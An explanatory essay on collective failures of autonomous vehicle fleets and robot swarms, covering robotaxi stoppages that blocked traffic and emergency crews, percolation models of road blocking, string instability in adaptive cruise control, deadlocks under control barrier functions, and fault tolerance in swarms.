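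The accounts also differ on what happened next. Customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but Ifeng Tech reports that Apollo Go suspended the service from 1 April and that most of the cars were still parked under covers in July. Quartr's summary fits the longer suspension better, because it forecasts a recovery in rides "as operations resume". Chinese authorities also paused new permits for driverless cars, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

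Stopping in a traffic lane was a poor response, whatever cut the cars off. Videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, so it could still move and had apparently been waiting for a command. Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside, as Waymo and Zoox say theirs would. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to cope with a lost connection by themselves. Pulling over would remove much of the danger of stopping in a fast lane, but the US companies' letters describe it for one car at a time. If several hundred cars lost their connection together, they would all need roadside space at once.

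## What many stopped vehicles do to a city

The harm from stopped cars can grow faster than their number. On a street with two lanes in one direction, drivers can pass one stopped car with a short delay, but a second car stopped beside it blocks all traffic in that direction. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who spent 50 minutes at a junction behind two Waymo cars that didn't move when the light turned green.

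### The chance that stopped cars block a road

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated how many internet-connected cars hackers would have to disable at once to block a road, and then a whole street network. They used percolation theory, the study of when randomly scattered obstacles join into a barrier.

A barrier across a road needs one stopped car in every lane, with the cars in neighbouring lanes so close together that nobody can steer between them. If the cars stop at random places, the probability of at least one barrier is

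P = 1 − [1 − q^(m − 1)]^(n^m), where q = (s/L)(2 − s/L) and n = ρL.

Here m is the number of lanes, L is the length of the road, and ρ is the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, so each lane has n = ρL stopped cars. Another car can pass between two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes only if their centres are at least a distance s apart, measured along the road. Vivek and colleagues set s at 14 metres, twice the length of road that a car occupies in dense traffic. The chance that two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are closer than s is q. A barrier forms across m lanes when one stopped car in each lane is closer than s to the next, which requires m − 1 such pairs. There are n^m ways to pick one stopped car from each lane.

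If a two-lane road is 1 km long and has six stopped cars in each lane, q is about 0.028 and there are 36 possible pairs with one car from each lane. The chance that no pair forms a barrier is 0.972^36, or about 0.36. The road therefore has about a 64% chance of being blocked, which Vivek and colleagues round to 60%. Six cars per kilometre per lane is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

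The table applies the formula to other cases on a 1 km road.

| Stopped cars per km per lane | Chance of a block, two lanes | Chance of a block, three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

Doubling the density from three to six makes a block roughly three times as likely on a two-lane road and about seven times as likely on a three-lane road. Losing a lane also makes a block much more likely, and the event that stops the cars can itself close lanes. When heavy rain flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco in November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in the city's traffic, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

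The formula treats every combination of cars as independent, even though many combinations share a car. It still matched computer simulations of traffic almost exactly. It did equally well when Vivek and colleagues took the positions of real cars from a US government dataset and treated a random selection of them as stopped.

### When a street network breaks up

Vivek and colleagues applied the formula to Manhattan, randomly marking each street as open or blocked with a probability that depended on its length and number of lanes. They then checked which junctions a driver could still reach from each of the others.

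With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small parts of the street network are cut off. Near the critical density of 13, the network splits into separate areas of similar size, and above 20 almost every street is blocked. At the critical density, the stopped cars amount to about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of those present in medium traffic. This density is higher than the table might suggest because city blocks are short and drivers can go around a closed one. At 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, a two-lane block 100 metres long has about a 40% chance of being closed, compared with 99% for a full kilometre.

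More than 95% of Manhattan's street segments stay open when fewer than about 2,500 cars are stopped across the borough. Blockages can still be severe locally. In one simulation, 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

Even 95% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model counts a hospital as accessible if any open route leads to it, however long the detour. If 5% of road segments are closed at random, an ambulance on a planned route of 20 segments has a 64% chance of meeting at least one closure.

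### Comparing the model with real stoppages

The San Francisco stoppage in December 2025 followed a surge in requests for help, and the Wuhan stoppage in March 2026 apparently followed a lost connection. Both were far below the model's threshold of 2,500 cars. Axios put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars at the time of the blackout. Even if all of them had stopped at once, they would have been well short of the threshold, in a city with twice Manhattan's area.

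A rough estimate of density gives the same answer. San Francisco covers about 120 square kilometres, and the blackout affected about 30% of it. If each square kilometre has 15 km of two-lane street, the affected area has about 1,080 lane-kilometres. If all 829 Waymo cars that were there at some point had stopped at once, there would have been 0.8 stopped cars per lane-kilometre, or 6% of the threshold. The real density was much lower because the stops were spread over hours. Even if the stops lasted half an hour on average and all fell between 5 and 11 pm, only about 130 cars would have been stationary at a time, or 1% of the threshold.

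In Wuhan, the 100 or more stopped cars would have reached the critical density only if they had all been on the same stretch of three-lane carriageway, about 2.5 km long, but they were on several major roads and expressways. Local blocking was still serious in both cities, partly because a real robotaxi fleet differs from the model in several ways.

The most important difference is that robotaxis gather where the passengers are, such as downtown, near stations and at events, instead of being scattered at random. Under the same assumptions about streets, reaching the threshold across all of San Francisco would take about 47,000 stopped cars, more than twice the national fleet Waymo plans for the end of 2027. Reaching it in one square kilometre would take 390, about a third of the cars Waymo now has in the city.

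Robotaxis also tend to stop in worse places than random. Vivek and colleagues left out blockages inside junctions because cars stopped at random would close only about one junction in Manhattan. But during the blackout, Waymo's cars waited for help at junctions. A few cars in a junction can close all the streets that meet there, whereas a mid-block barrier closes only one.

The formula also counts only complete blockages. In a separate simulation of a Manhattan-like grid, Vivek and colleagues found that traffic slows well before the network breaks up, as queues form behind individual stopped cars. Most jams start this way, and it probably better describes what happened in both cities.

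Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. It keeps every stopped car in place, but nearly all the cars that stopped in the blackout eventually drove on by themselves. It also leaves out drivers who use the pavement or the opposite side of the road. For a one-lane street, the formula gives a 100% chance of being blocked at any density above zero, even if the street probably has no stopped car on it.

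The model is most useful for showing how blocking grows with the number of stopped cars. Its threshold of 13 is a poor safety limit for a robotaxi fleet, because stopped cars can seriously disrupt a city long before its street network breaks up.

### Delays to ambulances and fire engines

Emergency crews need more room than the model allows. If a fire engine takes up 13 metres of road instead of a car's 7, s rises from 14 to 20 metres, and the chance that the two-lane road in the example is blocked rises from 64% to 77%.

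During the San Francisco blackout, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. These were a tiny fraction of the 1,593 stops, so the total is a poor measure of this kind of harm.

A stopped car can also take emergency crews away from their work. A San Francisco fire chief told a hearing that a firefighter had left an emergency scene to deal with a Waymo car encroaching on it (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Someone had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times during the blackout, and first responders did so at least twice.

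Sometimes a car blocks a fire engine by responding normally to its siren. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said that engines had come nose to nose with Waymo cars that recognised the siren and stopped (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Stopping is often right on a wide road, where the engine can go around, but in a narrow street the car needs to reverse or pull into a gap. Crews can scan a code on the car to report the problem, but Elias said this works only some of the time.

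Robotaxis blocked ambulances twice after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026. First, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. Minutes later, four or five Waymo cars were backed up at a junction on the corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances, and ambulances began to queue behind them. Firefighters and police tried hand signals for several minutes, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance, according to the Austin Chronicle.

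City officials said the first blockage did not affect patient care. An ambulance service official said that crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and more than 20 units and other resources responded (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*). So the ambulance that had to turn around was one of many. The same delay could do more harm in a small town with one ambulance, or after an earthquake, when every ambulance is already busy.

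The evidence for a wider problem comes mostly from incident reports. Austin has logged 248 incidents involving autonomous vehicles since 2023, but it doesn't verify them, and the count includes collisions and near misses. In a letter of 8 July 2026, the US road-safety regulator told developers it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That puts the fault in the cars' design, which every car in a fleet shares.

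California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The 40-minute ambulance delay would exceed that limit. A ten-minute delay can easily kill someone whose heart has stopped, but it would fall within the limit.

### Robotaxis that block one another

Robotaxis also get in one another's way, as Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes they did during the blackout. A video from another occasion shows three Waymo cars blocking a residential street. Two appear to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped when it sensed them. Stopping was a reasonable response, but it added to the blockage.

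A human driver in such a jam can wave, back up a little or ask the next driver to move. A robotaxi that needs remote advice may be unable to follow it if another robotaxi is blocking the only way out.

The order in which helpers free stuck cars can greatly affect how long it takes to clear them. Suppose five cars are stuck in a line, only the front one can move, and each needs one minute of a helper's time. If the helper starts at the front, the line clears in five minutes. If the helper picks a waiting car at random each time, and helping a blocked car achieves nothing, the line takes an average of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 minutes to clear. For 20 cars, the times are 20 minutes and an average of 210 minutes. Real helpers should do better than random choice, because the cars' cameras show what is in front, and some cars will follow by themselves once the one ahead moves. But the extra work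 grows roughly with the square of the length of the line, and it comes when helpers are busiest.

### The San Francisco jam of July 2026

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in northern San Francisco after a fireworks display on the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery while stuck, and crews had to tow them away (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles. One resident sat in traffic for two hours, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Waymo staff and the local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to reach and clear the cars (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026).

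An electric car uses little energy while standing still, but a robotaxi's computers and sensors keep drawing power. Suppose a car heads for its depot with 5 kilowatt-hours left, and its electronics and air conditioning use 2 kilowatts. If it gets stuck on the way, its battery will be empty in two and a half hours, even if it never moves. That reserve would be ample for an ordinary trip across the city, so testing one car on an ordinary evening would not reveal a problem.

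If a stopped car's battery runs out, a remote helper can no longer get it moving. The car needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same jam. Meanwhile, the car holds up the vehicles behind it, some of which may be robotaxis that are also low on charge. As the jam continues, more cars run out of power and prolong it.

Other ways of moving the cars may also have failed. Many people in the area reported losing mobile phone service, which could have cut the cars off from their remote helpers. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the manual overrides meant for public safety crews had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

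Waymo's contribution to the jam is disputed. More than 100,000 people came for the fireworks, many in their own cars, and the bridge was closed. Lurie's letter attributed much of the disruption to Waymo's vehicles. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber blamed a few key obstructions by Waymo cars. Uber competes with Waymo for passengers, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation, but the explanation is plausible because a few stopped cars on the main way out can hold up thousands of people. Waymo could help settle this by publishing where each of its cars stopped and for how long.

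## When units that obey their own limits interact badly

A slowdown grows or shrinks along a line of cars depending on the gain, which is the size of one car's dip in speed divided by the size of the dip in front of it. Suppose the first car slows by 2 metres per second (m/s) and then recovers. With a gain of 1.1, the next car slows by 2.2 m/s and the one after it by 2.4 m/s. The twentieth follower slows by about 13.5 m/s, which is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times the original dip. If the line was travelling at 50 km/h, that car almost stops. With a gain of 0.95, that car would slow by only 0.7 m/s.

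### String stability

A line of vehicles has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next. The gain, which is the size of a follower's speed variation divided by that of the vehicle ahead, must be no more than 1 at every frequency, from a quick tap on the brakes to a slow drift in speed. A test with a leader at a steady speed checks only local stability, which is whether the follower returns to its proper speed and distance after a disturbance.

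Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, set out both conditions for adaptive cruise control (ACC), which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. For small disturbances, the car's acceleration is

a × (change in the gap) + b × (change in its own speed) + c × (change in the leader's speed).

For a wave of frequency ω, the square of the gain works out as

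(a² + c²ω²) / [(a − ω²)² + b²ω²].

Local stability requires only that a is positive and b negative. To keep the gain at or below 1 at every frequency, b² − c² must also be at least 2a. A car can therefore follow smoothly in every two-car test with a steady leader and still amplify waves.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, 2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. Each car followed a leader at speeds mostly between 35 and 75 mph, with its adaptive cruise control at the shortest and longest following distance settings. They fitted an equation of this type to each car using data from more than 1,200 miles of driving, and found all seven models string unstable at both settings. For a full-size saloon at the shortest setting, the fitted a is 0.052, b is −0.381 and c is 0.338, so b² − c² is less than a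 third of 2a. The fitted equation also includes a delay of about a second, and its gain peaks at about 1.28, for waves that last about 35 seconds.

They then put seven of these saloons in a line behind a lead car, which slowed from 50 to 44 mph. The dip grew from 6 mph to 25 mph by the last car, whose ACC switched off because the car had fallen below the system's minimum speed. On average, each car multiplied the dip by about 1.23, close to the calculated peak gain. At that rate, the first follower would have slowed by only 1 or 2 mph more than the lead car, a difference its driver might not have noticed.

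Other teams found the same problem in other cars. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a Swedish test in which five cars from four manufacturers were string unstable. In a second case they describe, seven cars that also steered themselves within their lanes drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked collisions. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (2021), Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues tested ten cars of different brands at 30 to 60 km/h on Hungarian test tracks and also found instability. They note that the law set no requirements for ACC, because regulators treat it as a comfort feature that the driver supervises.

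A more recent car failed even the local test. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, drove three cars with advanced driver assistance about 3,000 km in Germany in November 2023. One of them kept speeding up and slowing down by nearly 1 m/s, in a cycle of about 27 seconds, behind a leader at constant speed. The oscillation raised that car's estimated fuel use by only about 1%. When Donà and colleagues added the oscillation to the lead car in simulated lines of 20 vehicles, typical accelerations more than doubled. Traffic flow in the simulation fell by only 1.5%, though they warn of dramatic effects on the road network. The extra braking would matter more for comfort, energy use and safety margins than for congestion.

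None of these tests used robotaxis, which have different software and are often electric. Electric cars may do better. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, compared ten electric and ten combustion cars under ACC. The electric cars' speed differed from their cruising speed by a median of 0.39 m/s, against 0.66 m/s for the combustion cars. This difference measures how smoothly a car drives but not its gain, so a line of smooth cars could still amplify a wave.

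Human drivers are also a weak standard for comparison. In one experiment cited by Korbmacher and colleagues, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any bottleneck. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial ACC could still amplify waves less than people do, although Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that it often does worse.

A fleet of identical cars has an extra disadvantage, because every car amplifies the same wave frequency most and the peak gains multiply. In mixed traffic, different models amplify different frequencies most, so a wave that grows a lot at one car may grow less, or even shrink, at the next.

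### Rules meant to prevent every collision

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proved that no cars will collide on a multi-lane road if all of them follow the rules at all times. The main rule is a minimum distance from the car in front:

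d = vᵣρ + ½Aρ² + (vᵣ + Aρ)² / 2m − v_f² / 2M,

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. A is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, m is the least it will brake afterwards, and M is the most the front car will brake. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. If both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), ρ is half a second, A is 0.3 g, m is 0.6 g and M is 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, the minimum distance is about 40 metres.

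If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least m after its response time, until the gap is safe again. Similar rules limit sideways movement. The proof starts from a moment when the distance is safe. Before any collision, the distance must first become unsafe, and a car that responds properly from that moment avoids the collision.

The proof needs several premises, and most objections to them come from people who want to improve RSS. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines RSS as part of a joint project supported by Intel, which was testing RSS with Mobileye.

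The premise that the front car never brakes harder than an assumed maximum, M, can fail. The car behind cannot determine the front car's true limit, which better tyres or brakes can raise. A car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than its brakes could stop it. If the car behind then hits it and stops just as abruptly, the premise fails for the third car too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher M covers more cases but makes driving more defensive. With no limit on M, each car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still.

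The guarantee assumes that the rear car can always brake at a rate of at least *m*. Worn brakes, a puddle or a downhill slope can make this false, and the road can change from dry to icy during the stop. Koopman and colleagues calculate that a car on ice may need a gap of up to 727 metres at 90 km/h if it assumes nothing about the front car's brakes. They propose using different values for different conditions, so that cars need such long gaps only when there may be ice. The guarantee then depends on the car recognising the conditions correctly.

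*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) restates the no-accident claim with three premises: the car knows the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, no vehicle fails, and other road users stay within foreseeable limits. The first premise depends on sensors, which all have some error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address these errors by having at least two independent systems detect each object, although those systems may still share a weakness.

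The proof treats the distance between the cars as smallest when both have stopped, because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. If the rear car has the better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though the formula puts its stopping point further back. For example, if the rear car brakes at 1 g and the front car at 0.6 g, with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. The corrected version by Koopman and colleagues gives 3.6 metres.

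*On a road where all lanes run the same way, a car can obey its rules for all its neighbours at once.* Each rule for following another car sets a maximum acceleration, so the car can obey them all by obeying the strictest. This works because a car has no duty to speed up for one approaching from behind. If it did, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. The basic rules can conflict in this way where routes with different shapes cross or merge, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add rules about right of way.

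These objections limit the proof to situations where its premises hold, but they do not refute it. Even in those situations, RSS prevents collisions but not traffic jams. A line of cars that obeys it perfectly could still amplify a small dip in speed until the cars at the back have to stop.

### Robots that never collide but get stuck

An open warehouse floor has no lanes, so it is often unclear which robot is following the other. Engineers often keep robots there within a set of safe states by using a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The controller must not let h fall faster than αh per second, where α is a constant, so a robot must approach the edge more slowly the closer it gets. For two robots that must stay at least a distance D apart, h can be d² − D², where d is the distance between their centres. At each moment the controller chooses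 the motion closest to the robot's planned one that satisfies the constraint for every pair. Ten robots form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, although only pairs that are close together matter.

The constraints can conflict because robots need time to brake. If they could stop instantly, standing still would satisfy every constraint. Suppose three robots travel in a row and the first one stops. The second must brake at 2 m/s² or more to avoid hitting it. The third is close behind and can brake at only 1 m/s², so it will hit the second if the second brakes any harder than that. No acceleration of the second robot satisfies both constraints.

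Some controllers allow a small breach of a constraint, called slack, and penalise it heavily. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, show that part of the slack comes from limited braking and remains no matter how large the penalty is. They calculate an upper bound on the slack and enlarge the safety margin to compensate, so the robots stay within the original safe set.

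Even when every constraint can be satisfied, the robots may not reach their destinations. Suppose two robots approach a crossing on fixed tracks, one from the west and one from the south. They travel at 1 m/s, cannot reverse and must keep their centres at least 1 metre apart. If both are x metres from the crossing and α is 1 per second, the constraint limits each robot's speed to

(2x² − 1) / 4x metres per second.

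The robots start to slow down 2.2 metres from the crossing. At 1 metre they are moving at 0.25 m/s, and by about 0.7 metres they have almost stopped. Neither can go first, because it would be less than a metre from the other when it reached the middle. Both robots are safe, but they stay there until someone moves one of them.

A rule that each robot gives way to any robot on its right solves the problem if the robots apply it early enough. The robot from the west waits for the one from the south. If a third robot comes from the east, it goes first, followed by the one from the south and then the one from the west. But if a fourth comes from the north, every robot has another on its right, and all four wait forever. A test with two or three robots would not have revealed this deadlock.

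Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems*, proved that robots under this type of control can deadlock, and that deadlocks occur at the edge of the safe set, where the push towards the goal exactly balances the push away from the other robots. Analysing deadlocks becomes roughly exponentially harder as the number of robots grows, so checking every arrangement in a large fleet is impractical. The paper also gives a method for resolving deadlocks that each robot can run without a central controller, with a proof that the robots then reach their goals without colliding.

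More recent work tries to prevent deadlocks or detect them as they form. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator that shows when robots need to start resolving a deadlock. Rostomyan and colleagues let designers set how readily each robot yields to each of the others, and derive conditions on these settings that rule out deadlock. In their simulations, the method also worked when robots failed, which many priority rules don't account for. Deadlock is therefore solvable for robots that behave as the equations assume.

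### The Ocado warehouse fire

Robots collect goods from a storage grid at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided on the grid and caused a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). About 800 staff left the building, and 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended. They took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Nobody was hurt, and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid.

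The day after Ocado's statement, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade still considered the cause unclear. Ocado's account is probably right, since the company had access to the robots' records and little reason to blame its own machines wrongly. But Ocado did not explain in its statement why the robots collided. A broken robot, a positioning error or a route-planning mistake could have been the cause, so the fire is not clear evidence that robots working within their limits can collide. It does show that a collision between three small machines can empty a whole building. An earlier fire, which destroyed Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019, began with an electrical fault at a battery charging unit, not a collision, according to RTÉ's *Ocado says Andover fire was caused by electrical fault*.

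### When per-unit guarantees do combine

A limit on one unit can protect a whole fleet if it covers the unit's effect on its neighbours, as a limit on gain does. If every car's gain is at most 1 at every frequency, a line of cars will not amplify a small wave, regardless of the line's length or who made the cars. Cars with a low gain can also offset amplification by others. One car with a gain of 0.5 cancels the amplification of seven cars with a gain of 1.1 each, if these gains apply to the same wave. Korbmacher and colleagues cite an experiment in which one car with automated speed control noticeably smoothed the traffic among 21 cars on a circular track.

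The simplest way to lower the gain is to leave a longer gap, but this takes up more road. The saloon that Gunter and colleagues tested would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8 to be string stable, assuming no delay and no change to its other settings. At motorway speeds, a lane could carry less than half as many of these cars at the longer gap. Cars that exchange data by radio can follow more closely. Korbmacher and colleagues report a test in which four cars were unstable with ordinary ACC and stable when they communicated, and another in which communication allowed gaps of 0.6 seconds. Radio may not be necessary, however. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, found that a car can be string stable in a wide range of situations if its radar tracks two vehicles ahead instead of one.

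Individual guarantees against collisions combine only if each unit's assumptions about the others are correct. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, points out that no car can guarantee its future safety without such assumptions. Suppose one company's cars assume that other cars brake at no more than 0.8 g, but a second company's cars can brake at 1 g. With the other values from the RSS example, the first company's cars will follow 8 metres too closely at 90 km/h, even though both companies' cars obey their own rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values. Both companies would then assume the same braking limit, and the second would also have to keep its cars from exceeding it.

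Each unit must also always have an action available that satisfies all its constraints at once. For robots that need time to brake, this means starting to slow down early enough, with a margin that allows for the robots behind as well as those in front.

None of this ensures that the robots keep moving. That requires a separate guarantee that they never wait for one another in a circle. At the crossing, a fixed ranking provides that guarantee. If the four robots are numbered and the lowest number goes first, that robot can always move unless it has broken down.

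## Failures in robot swarms and drone formations

A robot swarm is a group of many simple, usually identical robots with no central controller. Each robot reacts only to what it senses nearby and to messages from its neighbours. The group's behaviour emerges from these reactions and is not written into any robot's program. Engineers often claim that swarms are robust because the other robots carry on when a few fail.

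*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) sets out several versions of the claim that robot swarms are robust. One is that a swarm has no central controller, so no single failure can disable it. Others are that simple robots seldom break, that a swarm can lose some robots and still do its job, and that it may even cope with robots whose faults work against the group.

The claim about single failures holds only for random hardware faults, which Winfield and Nembrini analyse. It does not cover a defect in the software that all the robots share.

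Winfield and Nembrini considered six hardware faults that a robot in their swarm could have and five things that the swarm could do, such as staying together or moving to a beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six were serious. All six serious cases involved a robot that could not move but still communicated. The swarm stays together because robots turn back when they start to lose radio contact with their neighbours, so a stationary robot with a working radio holds the others back. A robot that loses all power does almost no harm, because the others drive around it.

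### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured this effect with ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots. The robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot kept a short distance from its neighbours and turned towards the middle of the group after 2.5 seconds without needing to avoid anything.

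Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots at the front were lit and shaded those behind them. The lit robots kept slightly further from their neighbours, which made the whole group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The method needed at least five robots.

Bjerknes and Winfield considered three types of failure. A robot that fails completely becomes an obstacle. A robot whose infrared sensors fail may wander off, which slows the swarm but does not stop it from reaching its destination. A robot whose motors fail keeps signaling, so the others treat it as a member of the group and stay near it.

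The researchers timed how long the swarm took to recover when one robot failed completely and when only its motors failed, with ten runs for each case. They counted the swarm as recovered once every other robot had got clear of the failed one. The baseline is the time the swarm would take to leave the failed robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm down.

| Failure | Mean recovery time | Standard deviation |
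|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One complete failure | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two complete failures | 453 s | 172 s |
| One motor-only failure | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two motor-only failures | 1,279 s | Not given; the swarm arrived in 6 of 10 runs |

The gap between 328 and 387 seconds could be due to chance, but the jump to 879 seconds is too large for that. The mean of 1,279 seconds presumably covers only the six successful runs, so it understates the harm from two motor-only failures. Even in those runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. With only ten runs, the true chance of a breakdown could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

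### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield first modelled the swarm as a system that works as long as at least k of its N robots do. If failures are independent, the probability that it still works after time t is

P = Σ C(N, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)^(N − i), summed from i = k to N, with r = e^(−t/T).

T is a robot's mean time to failure, set at eight hours based on a study that tracked 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. The chance that one robot still works at time t is r, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. E-pucks are suspected of failing more often because of their battery connector.

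A swarm of ten robots that needs at least five to survive (k = 5) has a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 minutes and 29% after eight hours. If a swarm of 20 also needed only five survivors, its reliability after eight hours would be 91%, so extra robots appear to help a great deal.

This version of the model leaves out the time the swarm loses whenever a robot fails. The swarm's diameter grows with the square root of N, and its speed falls by the same factor. On average it has to travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind, so the recovery time is proportional to N. A motor-only failure delayed a swarm of ten robots by 879 seconds, which gives 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm.

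Bjerknes and Winfield also raised k to 90% of N, because the swarm always recovered when one robot in ten had a motor-only failure but often did not when two did. The table applies their revised model to one recovery period.

| Robots | Recovery time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Expected failures in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 1 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 2 | 1.2 | 89% |
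| 40 | 59 min | 4 | 4.6 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 min | 8 | 17 | Under 1% |

The expected number of failures grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and takes longer to recover. The number of failures it can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size. Expected failures exceed that number at about 35 robots, and a swarm of 40 has a reliability of only about 0.5. Raising the robots' mean time to failure from eight hours to 24 increases the maximum swarm size for a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70.

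These figures come from one task and one set of rules, and Bjerknes and Winfield had no data on more than ten robots to support the 90% threshold. Their model overstates the risk by treating every breakdown as a motor-only failure, although the eight-hour figure covers breakdowns of all kinds. But it also assumes that failures are independent, which understates the risk. Robots that leave their chargers together, for example, may run out of power together.

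The result also depends on the robots needing each other to do the task. If each robot can search a room by itself, a broken one delays the job but does not hold the others back. Bjerknes and Winfield reply that one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that swarms are robust. They are right, but one counterexample does not show how many practical swarms have the same weakness.

### Removing faulty robots

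A robot with failed motors would do less harm if it also stopped signalling, because the others would then treat it as an obstacle. Some researchers therefore shut faulty robots down. Bjerknes and Winfield cite a method, inspired by fireflies flashing in unison, in which working robots detect failed ones and drag them away. They warn that partial failures are harder to detect and argue that large swarms need something like an immune system.

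Shutting robots down can create a different problem. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated groups of 5, 10 or 20 robots carrying objects to a base for 15 minutes while their motors and sensors gradually wore out. Robots that shut down where they stood got in the way of working robots, which had to spend longer near them to get past. As a result, more robots failed there and the obstacle grew. In narrow corridors, the robots that had shut down sometimes blocked all traffic. A rule about who goes first can clear a deadlock between working robots, but it can't clear a blockage of robots that no longer move.

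O'Keeffe's alternative is to predict failures and send a worn robot back to base while it can still drive. In an open arena where robots knew their own positions, they collected 64% to 137% more objects with this method than when worn robots were shut down. Much of the difference arose because the fault detector triggered shutdowns too early. Compared with ideally timed shutdowns, the predictive method performed between 6% worse and 6% better. It did much worse when five robots relied on one another to navigate, because they were too few to stay in contact.

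The detector looks partly for robots that behave differently from the rest. In the simulations each robot wore out at its own rate, which suits this approach. If dust clogged every robot's motors at the same rate, the detector would work less well, because the faulty behaviour would also be the normal behaviour. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) also found no earlier swarm method for detecting and recovering from faults that come and go, as a loose wire might cause.

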